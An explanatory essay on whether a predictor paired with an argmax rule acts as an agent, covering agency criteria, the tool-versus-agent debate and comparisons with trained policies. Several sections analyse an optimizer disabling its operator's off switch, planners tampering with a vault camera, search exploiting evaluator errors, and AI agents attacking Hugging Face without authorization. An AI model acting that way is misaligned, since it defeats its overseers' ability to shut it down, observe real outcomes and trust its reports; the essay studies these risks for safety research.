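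### Forecasting only short horizons

A designer can make forecasts depend less on later choices by counting only results in the near future. This also limits how far a world model's errors can accumulate. But the system then ignores later benefits and harms. Suppose the fruit grower has enough water to run the sprinklers for one night. Using them tonight gains $9,000, but saving the water for a harder frost tomorrow would gain $30,000. A system that counts only tonight's results would use the water now, leaving the grower $21,000 worse off.

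Searching over whole plans avoids having to assume how people would make the next few choices. In the fork example, the plan "enter and take the good branch" has a forecast of 10, even if people rarely carry it out. But there are often too many plans to forecast them all.

Laidlaw and colleagues combine the two approaches by searching every plan for the first few steps, then estimating the remaining value with random play. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) found that this limited search also identifies the best action in many benchmark environments with random events. Random play estimates value poorly when success requires many more precise choices after the search ends, because even the right first action then looks almost worthless.

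## Whether a predictor with an argmax is an agent

An automatic loop that forecasts the results of its options and takes the best one can act as if it had a goal, even if its predictor has none. We can therefore ask separately whether the predictor shapes its forecasts to serve goals of its own, and whether the predictor and the rule that picks the best option together pursue a goal, changing their actions as needed to keep producing a certain result. Suppose a predictor honestly forecasts frost damage in an orchard and has no goal of protecting the crop. Software that acts on its forecasts will still run sprinklers on one night and light heaters on another, protecting the crop under many different conditions.

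### Four criteria of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a system as an agent if people can usefully understand its behavior as an attempt to achieve an objective. One difficulty is that a rock of the right size to block a pipe also behaves as if it were trying to stop the water.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Discovering Agents* by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

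Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If experimenters change the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. They count the mouse's choice of direction as a decision because it changes in this way.

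Kenton and colleagues identify the goal by cutting the links between a variable and its later effects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means to the goal of getting the cheese.

Whether a system passes the test can depend on whether we count the process that created it as part of the system. If a heater starts cooling the room instead of heating it, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on in cold weather, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually fails the test once training stops, but the whole training process passes.

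*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no verdict with a degree, based on how accurately a supposed goal predicts the system's behavior. A simple measure of this kind is the average of

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{random choice})}$$

Suppose a driver has eight routes to choose from. If the driver always takes the fastest, the goal of saving time scores ln 8, or about 2.08. If the driver takes the fastest route 60% of the time and splits the remaining trips evenly among the other seven, the score is about 0.63. If the driver chooses at random, it is zero. The paper also criticizes Kenton and colleagues' test because researchers can draw the same causal model with or without separate variables for its rules and probabilities, and the test finds an agent only if those variables are included.

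LawZero judges how agentic a system is by three graded components, which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence in *The Scientist AI*. Affordances are the actions available to the system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favor behavior that leads to the ones it prefers. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and the researchers expect that removing any one of them would greatly reduce the risk.

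### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies these criteria to four systems. The last is a loop that chooses from a broad set of actions, evaluates outcomes far into the future and carries out its choices without human approval.

| Criterion | Route planner | Chess engine | Predictor that a person consults once | Automatic loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Agent that aims at short trips | Agent that aims at winning | At most, aims at accuracy | Agent that aims at high utility |
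| Kenton and colleagues' test | Passes if it receives current traffic data | Fails if its rules are fixed, unless its design process counts | Passes only together with its training, with accuracy as the goal | Passes if its forecasts reflect changes in the world |
| How well a goal predicts behavior | Well, for short trips | Well, for winning | Well for accuracy, poorly for other outcomes | Well for high forecast utility |
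| Fornasiere and colleagues' components | Has a goal but very few affordances | Has a goal but can only make chess moves | Intelligent, with no goal and few affordances | High on all three if the predictor is capable |

Whether a chess engine is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test can depend on whether its design process is included. If a tournament announced that the checkmated player would win, an engine with fixed rules would keep trying to checkmate its opponent. The engine alone is therefore no more an agent than the thermostat, although it may beat every human player under the normal rules. Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed simply because it prefers winning to losing.

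The criteria also classify the predictor differently. Kenton and colleagues analyze an "actor-critic" system, which is close to a predictor with an argmax rule. The critic outputs the expected reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest output. Their method classifies both as agents, the critic with the goal of minimizing its squared error and the actor with the goal of getting the highest number from the critic. Fornasiere and colleagues, by contrast, say that a classifier trained on the log score is not goal-directed, because its objective comes directly from making observations. Giving double weight to one class would introduce a preference.

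This disagreement is mostly about whether accuracy counts as a goal. Whether a predictor would falsify a forecast to steer a decision is a separate question, and the answer depends on how developers train it.

Whether the route planner counts as an agent depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Its choice of route passes the test, because it recommends a different road when traffic builds up and changes what driving along a road achieves. But if drivers began to ignore the top recommendation and take the one below it, an ordinary planner would keep the same ranking, so its choice of what to display fails the test. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents allow several plausible boundaries. Kenton and colleagues accept that the results of their own test depend on the variables in the model.

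### The argument that the loop is an agent

The case for calling the automatic loop an agent has four premises:

1. The rule takes an action because of the action's forecast results.
2. When the real results of the actions change, the forecasts change with them.
3. The loop's actions therefore change in whatever way keeps the expected utility highest.
4. Anything that behaves like this is an agent, even if none of its parts is one.

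In the frost example, the sprinklers have an expected utility of 77 and the heaters 74.8. If the pump breaks, running the sprinklers has the same result as doing nothing but still costs 5, so its expected utility drops to 63. The rule then selects the heaters without needing an instruction about broken pumps.

The literature offers some support for the claim that an agent can consist of parts that aren't agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition and requires, among other things, that a system can generate actions toward an objective and can represent how actions relate to outcomes. The predictor and the argmax rule meet both conditions only when combined, because the predictor doesn't select actions and the argmax rule has no model of outcomes.

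Kenton and colleagues also show how ignoring the combination of actor and critic can lead to a wrong conclusion. Paul Christiano had pointed out a seemingly reasonable diagram of the actor-critic system in which only the critic is an agent. A standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues reject this conclusion because the actor and critic jointly influence both. A simpler diagram that shows them as a single agent leads to the correct conclusion.

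However, the forecasts may not change when the world does. A predictor with fixed parameters and no information about the pump would still forecast 77 for the sprinklers, and the loop would keep running them. A person who hadn't heard about the pump would make the same mistake, but could notice the dry ground and investigate. The loop can respond only to information that reaches its predictor. Whether the loop is an agent therefore depends on the predictor's inputs and on how often developers retrain it.

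The forecasts may also be wrong. For example, one of Ha and Schmidhuber's game controllers did very well inside its learned model of the game but failed in the real game. Such a system reliably gets high forecasts without getting good results. It pursues a goal only in the limited sense that Kenton and colleagues' actor pursues a high number from the critic.

The goal came from the people who wrote the utility function, and one could say it belongs to them, but the loop would still light the heaters when the pump broke. Similarly, a chess engine still picks moves to win, even though its programmers chose that goal.

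A more damaging objection is that the definition of an agent is too weak to show much about danger. A controller with three ways to protect an orchard can pass Kenton and colleagues' test. It would fail a stricter account by Richard Ngo, which they mention and which includes self-awareness, planning and flexibility. So the argument succeeds for a loop with current and accurate forecasts, but the risk depends on which actions the loop can take and how far ahead it forecasts.

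### The dispute over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that AI safety researchers were neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with a summary of the likely results and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

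Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, because neither calculating a result nor displaying it is an instruction to maximize anything in the world. Programmers who can separate calculating an action from carrying it out can also leave out the second step. If better answers required more data, the tool could recommend collecting it and explain why, rather than collecting it itself.

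Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), replied that both steps hide difficult problems. In Karnofsky's sketch, the tool scores every possible action, but no program can do that for a hard problem. Proving that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer took decades of mathematics and computing, even though checking a given solution is easy. A tool that improved on such human work would need powerful methods for inventing plans, and its answers would depend on those methods as well as on the stated goal.

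Displaying the result isn't simple either, since people may not be able to check a long plan or a DNA sequence for a new drug. If the program chooses its explanation based on how it will affect the user, the explanation becomes an action too. Yudkowsky discussed an example where a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die whatever they do, and the patient commits suicide. This technically satisfies the request, because it ends the disease and the treatment costs nothing.

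Karnofsky's distinction still matters when a person can recognize a bad plan. In *Tools versus agents*, a program asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans, killing all humans and curing all diseases. A person who read both would reject the first, but an automatic argmax rule would carry it out if it scored higher. This protection disappears if people always approve the top recommendation, or if the summary they read omits the harmful part.

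Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people to remove this human step. If a person accounts for half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Human approval can also make decisions worse. In chess played with computer assistance, people at first improved on the programs' suggestions, but by around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

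Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system can learn better by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. An agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also compares the best possible systems, so it tells us little about the ones developers actually train. Choosing which calculation to run next doesn't require any preference about the outside world. The essay gives good reasons to expect that people will turn tools into agents, though Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents. It doesn't show that a tool is already an agent.

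Karnofsky later became more concerned about AI, as he described in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had once thought that the tool-agent distinction might explain why experts seemed unconcerned. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum post, asked how well the predictions in this dispute had held up. Language models could then do many kinds of tasks but rarely acted on their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show that developers have since moved in the direction Gwern expected.

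Some people make the stronger claim that any oracle is as much an agent as any other system once someone acts on its answers. The usual reply is that an agent selects its outputs to cause a certain result, so its outputs depend on how people will respond to them. A truthful oracle's outputs depend only on what is true, so its answers would stay the same if people responded differently, even though the result would change.

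Suppose the fruit grower distrusts the predictor and always takes the option with the second-highest forecast. An honest predictor still ranks the sprinklers first and the heaters second, so the grower lights the heaters. A system that selected its forecasts to get the best result for the orchard would rank the sprinklers second so that the grower would choose them. By this test, acting on a predictor's forecasts doesn't make the predictor an agent. But if the grower connects the forecasts to an argmax rule and to the pump, the combined system adapts to obstacles, so the reply doesn't show that the connected system is safe. The reply also needs an exception for self-fulfilling forecasts, since more than one answer may then be accurate.

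### When the best action is to gain resources or avoid shutdown

Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that goal-directed optimization nearly always leads to self-preservation and power-seeking, because these help with almost any objective. An argmax rule can select self-preserving or power-seeking actions without any desire for survival or power. Whether it does depends on the available actions, the time horizon and the utility function.

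Suppose a loop can produce one unit of output per step for $H$ steps. It can also spend the first $k$ steps acquiring equipment and then produce $g$ units per step. Acquiring the equipment gives a higher total if

$$g(H-k)>H,\qquad\text{or}\qquad H>\frac{gk}{g-1}$$

If the equipment takes five steps to acquire and doubles the output, the loop acquires it when the horizon is longer than 10 steps. If the equipment adds only 10% to the output, the horizon has to be longer than 55 steps.

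Shutdown works similarly. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each step that the operator will switch the loop off permanently, and that the loop can disable the switch at the start by giving up two units.

| Horizon in steps | Expected total if the switch stays | Total if the loop disables it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 18 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 48 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 98 |

The argmax rule disables the off switch at a horizon of 50 steps but not at 20. This can happen even if the predictor has no preference about being shut down, because an accurate forecast of the output has to include the chance of a shutdown. Kenton and colleagues make the related point that when a human can override a system's decisions, a system that maximizes utility will generally do worse if it ignores how the overrides work.

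Changing the utility function can reverse the result. If the loop loses one unit for every step it runs, for example because the goal is to save electricity, leaving the switch alone gives an expected total of −63.4 over 100 steps and disabling it gives −102. If the utility function gives the loop full credit for the steps it misses after a shutdown, leaving the switch alone gives 100 and disabling it gives 98.

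Capping utility is less reliable. Suppose the loop needs only five units and has 100 steps to produce them. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected total of 4.90, because a shutdown might come early. Disabling it gives 5, because there is time to make up the lost units, so the loop disables it. With a deadline of five steps, leaving the switch alone still gives 4.90 but disabling it gives only 3, so the loop leaves it alone.

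Researchers expect systems with many different goals to avoid shutdown, based on a counting argument. If shutdown leads to one outcome and continued operation can lead to any of nine others, a utility function chosen at random will rank one of those nine highest 90% of the time. However, people don't choose utility functions at random, and the argument assumes that the predictor-argmax loop can reach all nine outcomes.

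Whatever its utility function, the rule can only take actions that are among its candidates. A route planner can't disable its off switch, because all its candidates are routes. A chess engine gathers resources within the game, since capturing pieces helps it win, but it can't acquire a faster computer. A loop that can run any code or send any message has many ways to disable its off switch and acquire faster computers, even if its developers never listed them. It may still overlook a long plan if its forecasts assume that people will make the later choices, although repeated retraining on the loop's own behavior can remove that limit.

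### The vault and the camera

Even a perfectly accurate predictor can lead the argmax rule to a bad action if the utility function measures the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening.

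The report's best-known example is a diamond in a vault with automated defenses against thieves. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarizes the setup. The predictor takes the vault's video and a plan for operating the defenses, and it predicts the future video. A planner searches for a plan after which the predicted video still shows the diamond. With some invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

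| Plan | Chance that the video shows a diamond | Chance that the diamond is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The planner chooses the picture. The forecast of 0.99 is correct, so this isn't model exploitation. A less capable predictor that didn't account for the picture's effect might have forecast 0.60 for the second plan, and the planner would have made the better choice of locking the doors.

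One remedy is to define utility by whether the diamond is in the vault. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* restates this aim as distinguishing cases where the diamond really stays from cases where someone tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake. But the training data must then record whether the diamond was there. If people label the recordings by watching them, a predictor that forecasts what viewers would believe fits the labels as well as one that forecasts the truth, and fits them better when the camera fooled the viewers. Checks inside the vault would distinguish the two predictors, provided the plans don't also interfere with the checks.

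The loop can tamper with the camera even if the vault's predictor has no goal of its own. LawZero's proposal is consistent with this. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the software around a language model can give it goal-directedness that it lacks as a predictor, and an argmax rule is a very short example. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees about the predictor "do not preclude" its use in an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such systems to future work. Their design puts any agency the system needs in explicit code that people can audit, and uses the predictor's forecasts of harm to veto actions. In the vault, that veto would help only if the predictor forecast the loss of the diamond itself and not just what the camera would show.

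## Safety compared with learning a policy directly

In the vault example, the planner puts a picture in front of the camera because doing so makes the predicted video look best. A policy trained with rewards based on the same camera could learn to do the same without forecasting anything. Judging whether a predictor with an argmax rule is safer requires comparing it with the policies developers would otherwise train.

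### Four ways to train a policy

Imitation, also called behavior cloning, trains a policy to take the actions that people or other programs took in recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning lets a policy act, measures a reward, and makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. In approval training, an overseer rates each step separately, and the policy learns to take steps that get high ratings.

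The fourth way uses a sequence model, which learns to continue records of situations, actions and rewards. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced the best-known version. The developer specifies a high return (total reward), and the model outputs an action that tends to accompany such a return in the records. The model is also a predictor, but it forecasts actions given a result instead of results given an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, emphasizes that a single model trained for conditional prediction can cover both world modeling and policy learning.

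The frost example shows how the choices differ. Suppose past growers did nothing on 60% of frosty nights, ran sprinklers on 30% and lit heaters on 10%, regardless of the weather.

| System | Do nothing | Sprinklers | Heaters | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60% | 30% | 10% | 71.4 |
| Sequence model asked for a return of at least 80 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 72.2 |
| Sequence model asked for a return of 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 68.0 |
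| Accurate predictor with the argmax rule | 0% | 100% | 0% | 77.0 |

A return of 100 requires an undamaged crop and no spending, so only growers who did nothing and got lucky ever received it. A model conditioned on that return has learned to copy them, so it does nothing every night, although doing nothing is the worst option on average.

Reinforcement learning with the same utility as its reward would also end up choosing sprinklers, but only after trying the alternatives on many real or simulated nights. Approval training would produce whatever the overseer favors, so an overseer who thought only about saving the crop would train the policy to light heaters.

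### Stating and changing the objective

With a predictor and an argmax rule, people can read the utility function before the system runs and change it without retraining the predictor. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recorded movements without rewards. Their planner normally selects actions that bring the agent close to a goal state. To make the agent avoid that state instead, they reversed the sign of the planner's objective without changing the model.

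To take on a new task, an imitation policy would need demonstrations of it, and an ordinary reinforcement learning policy would need new rewards and more training. A sequence model can be given a different target return, but its training records still determine what counts as reward. Policies that take a goal or a written instruction as input can switch tasks immediately, although they may fail on kinds of goals that their training didn't cover.

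The best argument for the other methods is that people often can't write down what they want. A demonstration of careful driving includes many small courtesies that no one would think to put in a formula, and an overseer can reject a rude message without defining rudeness. An objective that people do write down can also be wrong, as in the vault example. So a readable utility function is much more useful when people can measure the result they care about than when they can only recognize it.

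### Seeing what the system is about to do

A planner's forecasts may also help people anticipate its behavior. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get a box permanently stuck.

The researchers trained four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned world model. DRC has neither a world model nor a planning algorithm, but it plays better when it gets more computation, as if it were planning internally. IMPALA shows no sign of planning. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

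For MuZero, the network succeeded 40% of the time when it was given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when it was also given the simulated plan that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions only moderately, and they didn't help predict whether the agent would step on a marked square that had no effect on the reward.

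However, a developer can also predict what an agent without a planner will do by running its policy in a world model. When Chung and colleagues did this with DRC and IMPALA, the predictions were better than those based on the planners' own plans, because the world model was very close to the real game. They then made accurate modeling harder by shrinking the model, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, or displaying the player in slightly wrong positions. Action predictions based on the planners' plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulated policies. The results for predictions about the marked square were mixed.

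The study therefore suggests that explicit planners have a limited advantage, mainly when no accurate simulator is available. It covers one game and four agents. The researchers also trained the world model to reproduce the whole image, including features irrelevant to the reward. Many robot planners predict only a list of numbers, from which a person can learn much less about why a plan looks good.

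Watching a policy is not enough to know how it will behave in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt) shows that even a competent agent's past behavior gives only upper and lower bounds on how strongly it will prefer one action to another in a changed environment. These bounds rule out an action in some cases but not in others. Knowledge of how the agent makes decisions can tighten them, and an explicit planner gives developers some of that knowledge.

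### Which errors grow

The argmax rule favors actions whose results the predictor overestimates. Imitation doesn't select for the mistakes that look best to an evaluator, but an imitation policy copies the demonstrators' mistakes and adds its own. These mistakes can accumulate over a long task. If a policy has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

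Training a policy directly doesn't prevent it from exploiting a flawed measure. In Gao and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning exploited errors in the reward model, just as best-of-$n$ sampling did.

Approval training reduces this danger by giving the overseer less to judge at once. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, the overseer compares ten actions at a time, while a planner can choose among ten billion plans. The advantage shrinks if a single action can be a long message or a computer program, because there are then a huge number of ways to mislead the overseer in one step. Steps that are each acceptable can also add up to a harmful plan.

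### Turner's argument about evaluating plans

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 against building an agent whose aim is to find plans that get a high evaluation. Suppose developers want diamonds and build a program that searches for plans rated highly by an evaluator, which estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. A plan that produces few diamonds but gets a huge estimate by mistake would meet the program's aim perfectly. The search therefore works against the evaluator, because it looks for the errors that the evaluator is meant to avoid.

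Turner contrasts this with an agent that wants diamonds and uses evaluations only as a means. If such an agent suspected that a plan looked good because of a mistake, it would have a reason to drop the plan. As an analogy, he compares a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he finds easier ways to impress her.

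The argument applies directly to an argmax rule that searches a large set of plans, because the rule evaluates each plan by the utility computed from the forecasts. It applies much less to a person comparing a few options, who is unlikely to come across one of the rare plans that the evaluator badly overrates.

Critics reply that Turner compares a flawed evaluator with a successfully trained agent. Developers who train an agent to want diamonds also have to judge its behavior. If they mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it, the agent may learn to want pictures, and a capable agent would then pursue them very effectively. Considering only a few plans doesn't remove the problem, because something has to generate those plans, and that process may have the wrong aim.

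They add that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the search can't find its remaining errors. The evaluator could examine both a plan and the reasoning behind it, and developers could improve the evaluator as the planner improves. Turner doubts that this would work, because a planner that understands the evaluator can also design its reasoning to be misleading. He thinks an agent with slightly wrong values can still act well, but that a single extreme error in an evaluation can determine which plan a search selects.

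An evaluator used to train a policy has to be right often enough during training to produce good aims, while an argmax planner's evaluator has to be right about every plan the search can reach for as long as the system runs. Turner's argument is a strong reason not to combine a fixed evaluator with an unlimited search. It doesn't show that a trained policy is safer, because nobody has shown how to give a capable agent the intended aims reliably. Softer choice rules, such as quantilizers, reduce the risk that the search will exploit the evaluator's errors, but they don't solve the problem of giving an agent the intended aims.

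### Learning from the same fixed data

Comparisons on fixed data show how well the methods handle poor data and new situations. Sobal and colleagues tested six methods on 23 datasets from two simple navigation tasks. Five learned policies, and the sixth planned with a world model. In one task, a point had to travel between two rooms through a door. One dataset contained good examples, and another contained no trips through the door.

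| Method | Success with good data | Success without trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with a goal as input (GCBC) | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (CRL) | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GCIQL) | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with two levels of policy (HIQL) | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned measure of distance (HILP) | 100% | 100% |
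| Planning with a world model (PLDM) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

Planning did worst when the training data was good. When the data included no trips through the door, planning did better than four of the policies but far worse than HILP, which learns how many steps separate two states. Planning had its clearest advantage when the researchers trained the systems on some maze layouts and tested them on others. Only the planner did well in that test, presumably because walls block movement in the same way even when the route changes. It also needed the least data, succeeding almost half the time after training on a few thousand recorded steps.

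The researchers were testing their own planner, and both tasks were predictable and visually simple. The advantage may not carry over to robot manipulation, where Jia and colleagues did better by averaging recorded demonstrations than by using a world model to choose among them.

Another question for sequence models is whether asking for a high return does more than imitating the best records. *Decision Transformer* tested this by training imitation policies on the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data by return, and on all of it. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, imitating the right share could match or beat other methods. On most of the Atari games tested, the sequence model did better than imitating any of these shares. It also didn't require the developer to find the right share, which takes trials in the real environment.

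Later comparisons disagree about when the sequence model is worth using. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared it with imitation and a pessimistic form of reinforcement learning. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, report that the earlier study's results favored the sequence model when rewards were rare or the data were poor. They then discarded the low-scoring records and trained a simpler network to imitate the rest. On robot tasks with rare rewards, this network did at least as well as the sequence model.

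These results don't rank all the approaches, because Sobal and colleagues didn't include a return-conditioned model. They suggest that good demonstrations favor learning a policy, while a new layout with familiar physics favors planning. Success rates are also an incomplete measure of safety, because they count a policy that stops in an unfamiliar maze and a planner that drives into a wall equally as failures, even though the crash does more damage.

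### Unintended goals from training

Reinforcement learning makes behavior that led to reward more likely, and several goals may fit the same rewards. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for reaching the customer's door, which is always green during training. The robot could learn to go to the customer's door or to any green door, and its training record would look the same either way. If the customer repaints the door another color, the robot may go to a neighbor's green door.

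The best argument for the separated design is that a predictor trained for accuracy on fixed records gets no reward for causing any result, and the argmax rule's goal is in a formula that people wrote. But training a policy to imitate fixed records doesn't reward results either, so the important difference, as with steering, is whether training rewards results.

Predictors can also learn to imitate agents that have goals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that a highly capable tool needs internal search and planning, which might discover dangerous strategies. Gwern considered this danger mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model, turned out to be good at imitating agents after learning only to predict text. If such a predictor forecasts an action's results by imitating a scheming person, its forecasts could include that person's deceptions, and reading the written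 utility function would not reveal them.

Directly trained policies can also fail seriously, as when AI agents attacked Hugging Face without authorization in July 2026. But a system that chose actions by maximizing a predictor's forecasts might have done the same with the same task and tools, so the incident isn't evidence that such a system would have avoided the attack.

### Capable policies contain world models

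Predicting results and learning a policy differ less for systems that can achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that such a system's policy must encode an approximate model of its environment, even if its developers never trained it to predict anything.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a robot's attempts to open a door succeed. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

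- Press the left button, then have the door open at most $k$ times in 100 attempts.
- Press the right button, then have the door open more than $k$ times in 100 attempts.

If the door opens 70% of the time, a capable robot presses the right button when $k$ is 60 and the left button when $k$ is 80. It switches at about 70, so the researcher learns the probability from the robot's choices without observing the door.

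Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat P$ the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for $n=101$ and 0.007 for $n=10{,}001$. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at $n=101$ is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable and still not encode the chance of a rare disaster.

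The theorem doesn't extend to agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in the very next step. Such an agent needn't encode any transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues construct one whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probability is. A policy trained on approval of single steps may be close to this kind of agent, although the overseer may need a world model to judge the steps well.

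Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the extracted model was low and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent can't avoid encoding a model by choosing at random, though the model that can be extracted is less accurate, and the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to handle far fewer kinds of goals than the original statement assumed.

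These results suggest that a general policy can't avoid the difficulty of modeling the world. If the data aren't enough to learn good forecasts for unfamiliar actions, they also aren't enough to learn a policy that reliably uses those actions for many goals. The results don't apply to a policy that does one narrow task. They also show only that a general policy encodes a model of the world, not that it uses the model to plan.

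People can still examine the model more easily in a separate predictor, which they can query directly, than in a policy, where they have to infer it from many choices. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has up to 2,000 transition probabilities, and at 50 choices each, extracting them would take 100,000 choices. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could use extracted models to check the plans of capable agents, but this would first require developing methods that work at a realistic scale. An agent that deliberately failed at certain goals could also distort the extracted model.

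### Combining planners and policies

Many systems use both a planner and a policy. MuZero uses its policy to find promising moves and a search to examine their predicted results. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the moves that the search selected, so the next search starts from better candidates. Douglas and colleagues point out that training a policy on search results can be seen as a remedy for predictor-policy incoherence, because the policy's predictions become more like the choices the system will actually make.

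Training a policy to copy a planner is called distillation. It can make the system much faster, since the policy chooses an action directly instead of comparing thousands of plans. But if developers then discard the planner, they lose the forecasts and the editable utility function, while the policy keeps the planner's mistakes. If the planner exploits errors in its world model, the policy will learn to take the same actions, but developers will no longer have the false forecasts that explain them. Developers could avoid some of this by keeping the predictor to check the policy's actions.

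A system can also keep the planner and have a policy propose the candidate plans. If the proposals are independent, this is best-of-$n$ sampling, which limits how much more likely the planner can make a harmful plan than it is under the policy. However, the system inherits any unintended goal that shapes the proposals. If the policy proposes only plans that tamper with the camera, the planner will pick the one with the best forecast.

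Thinker combines the two in another way. Its policy learns both which actions to simulate in the world model and how to use the results when it acts. People can inspect the simulated plans, which made Thinker about as predictable as MuZero in Chung and colleagues' test. But Thinker has no fixed rule for turning those simulations into an action, so a developer can't redirect it just by changing a utility formula.
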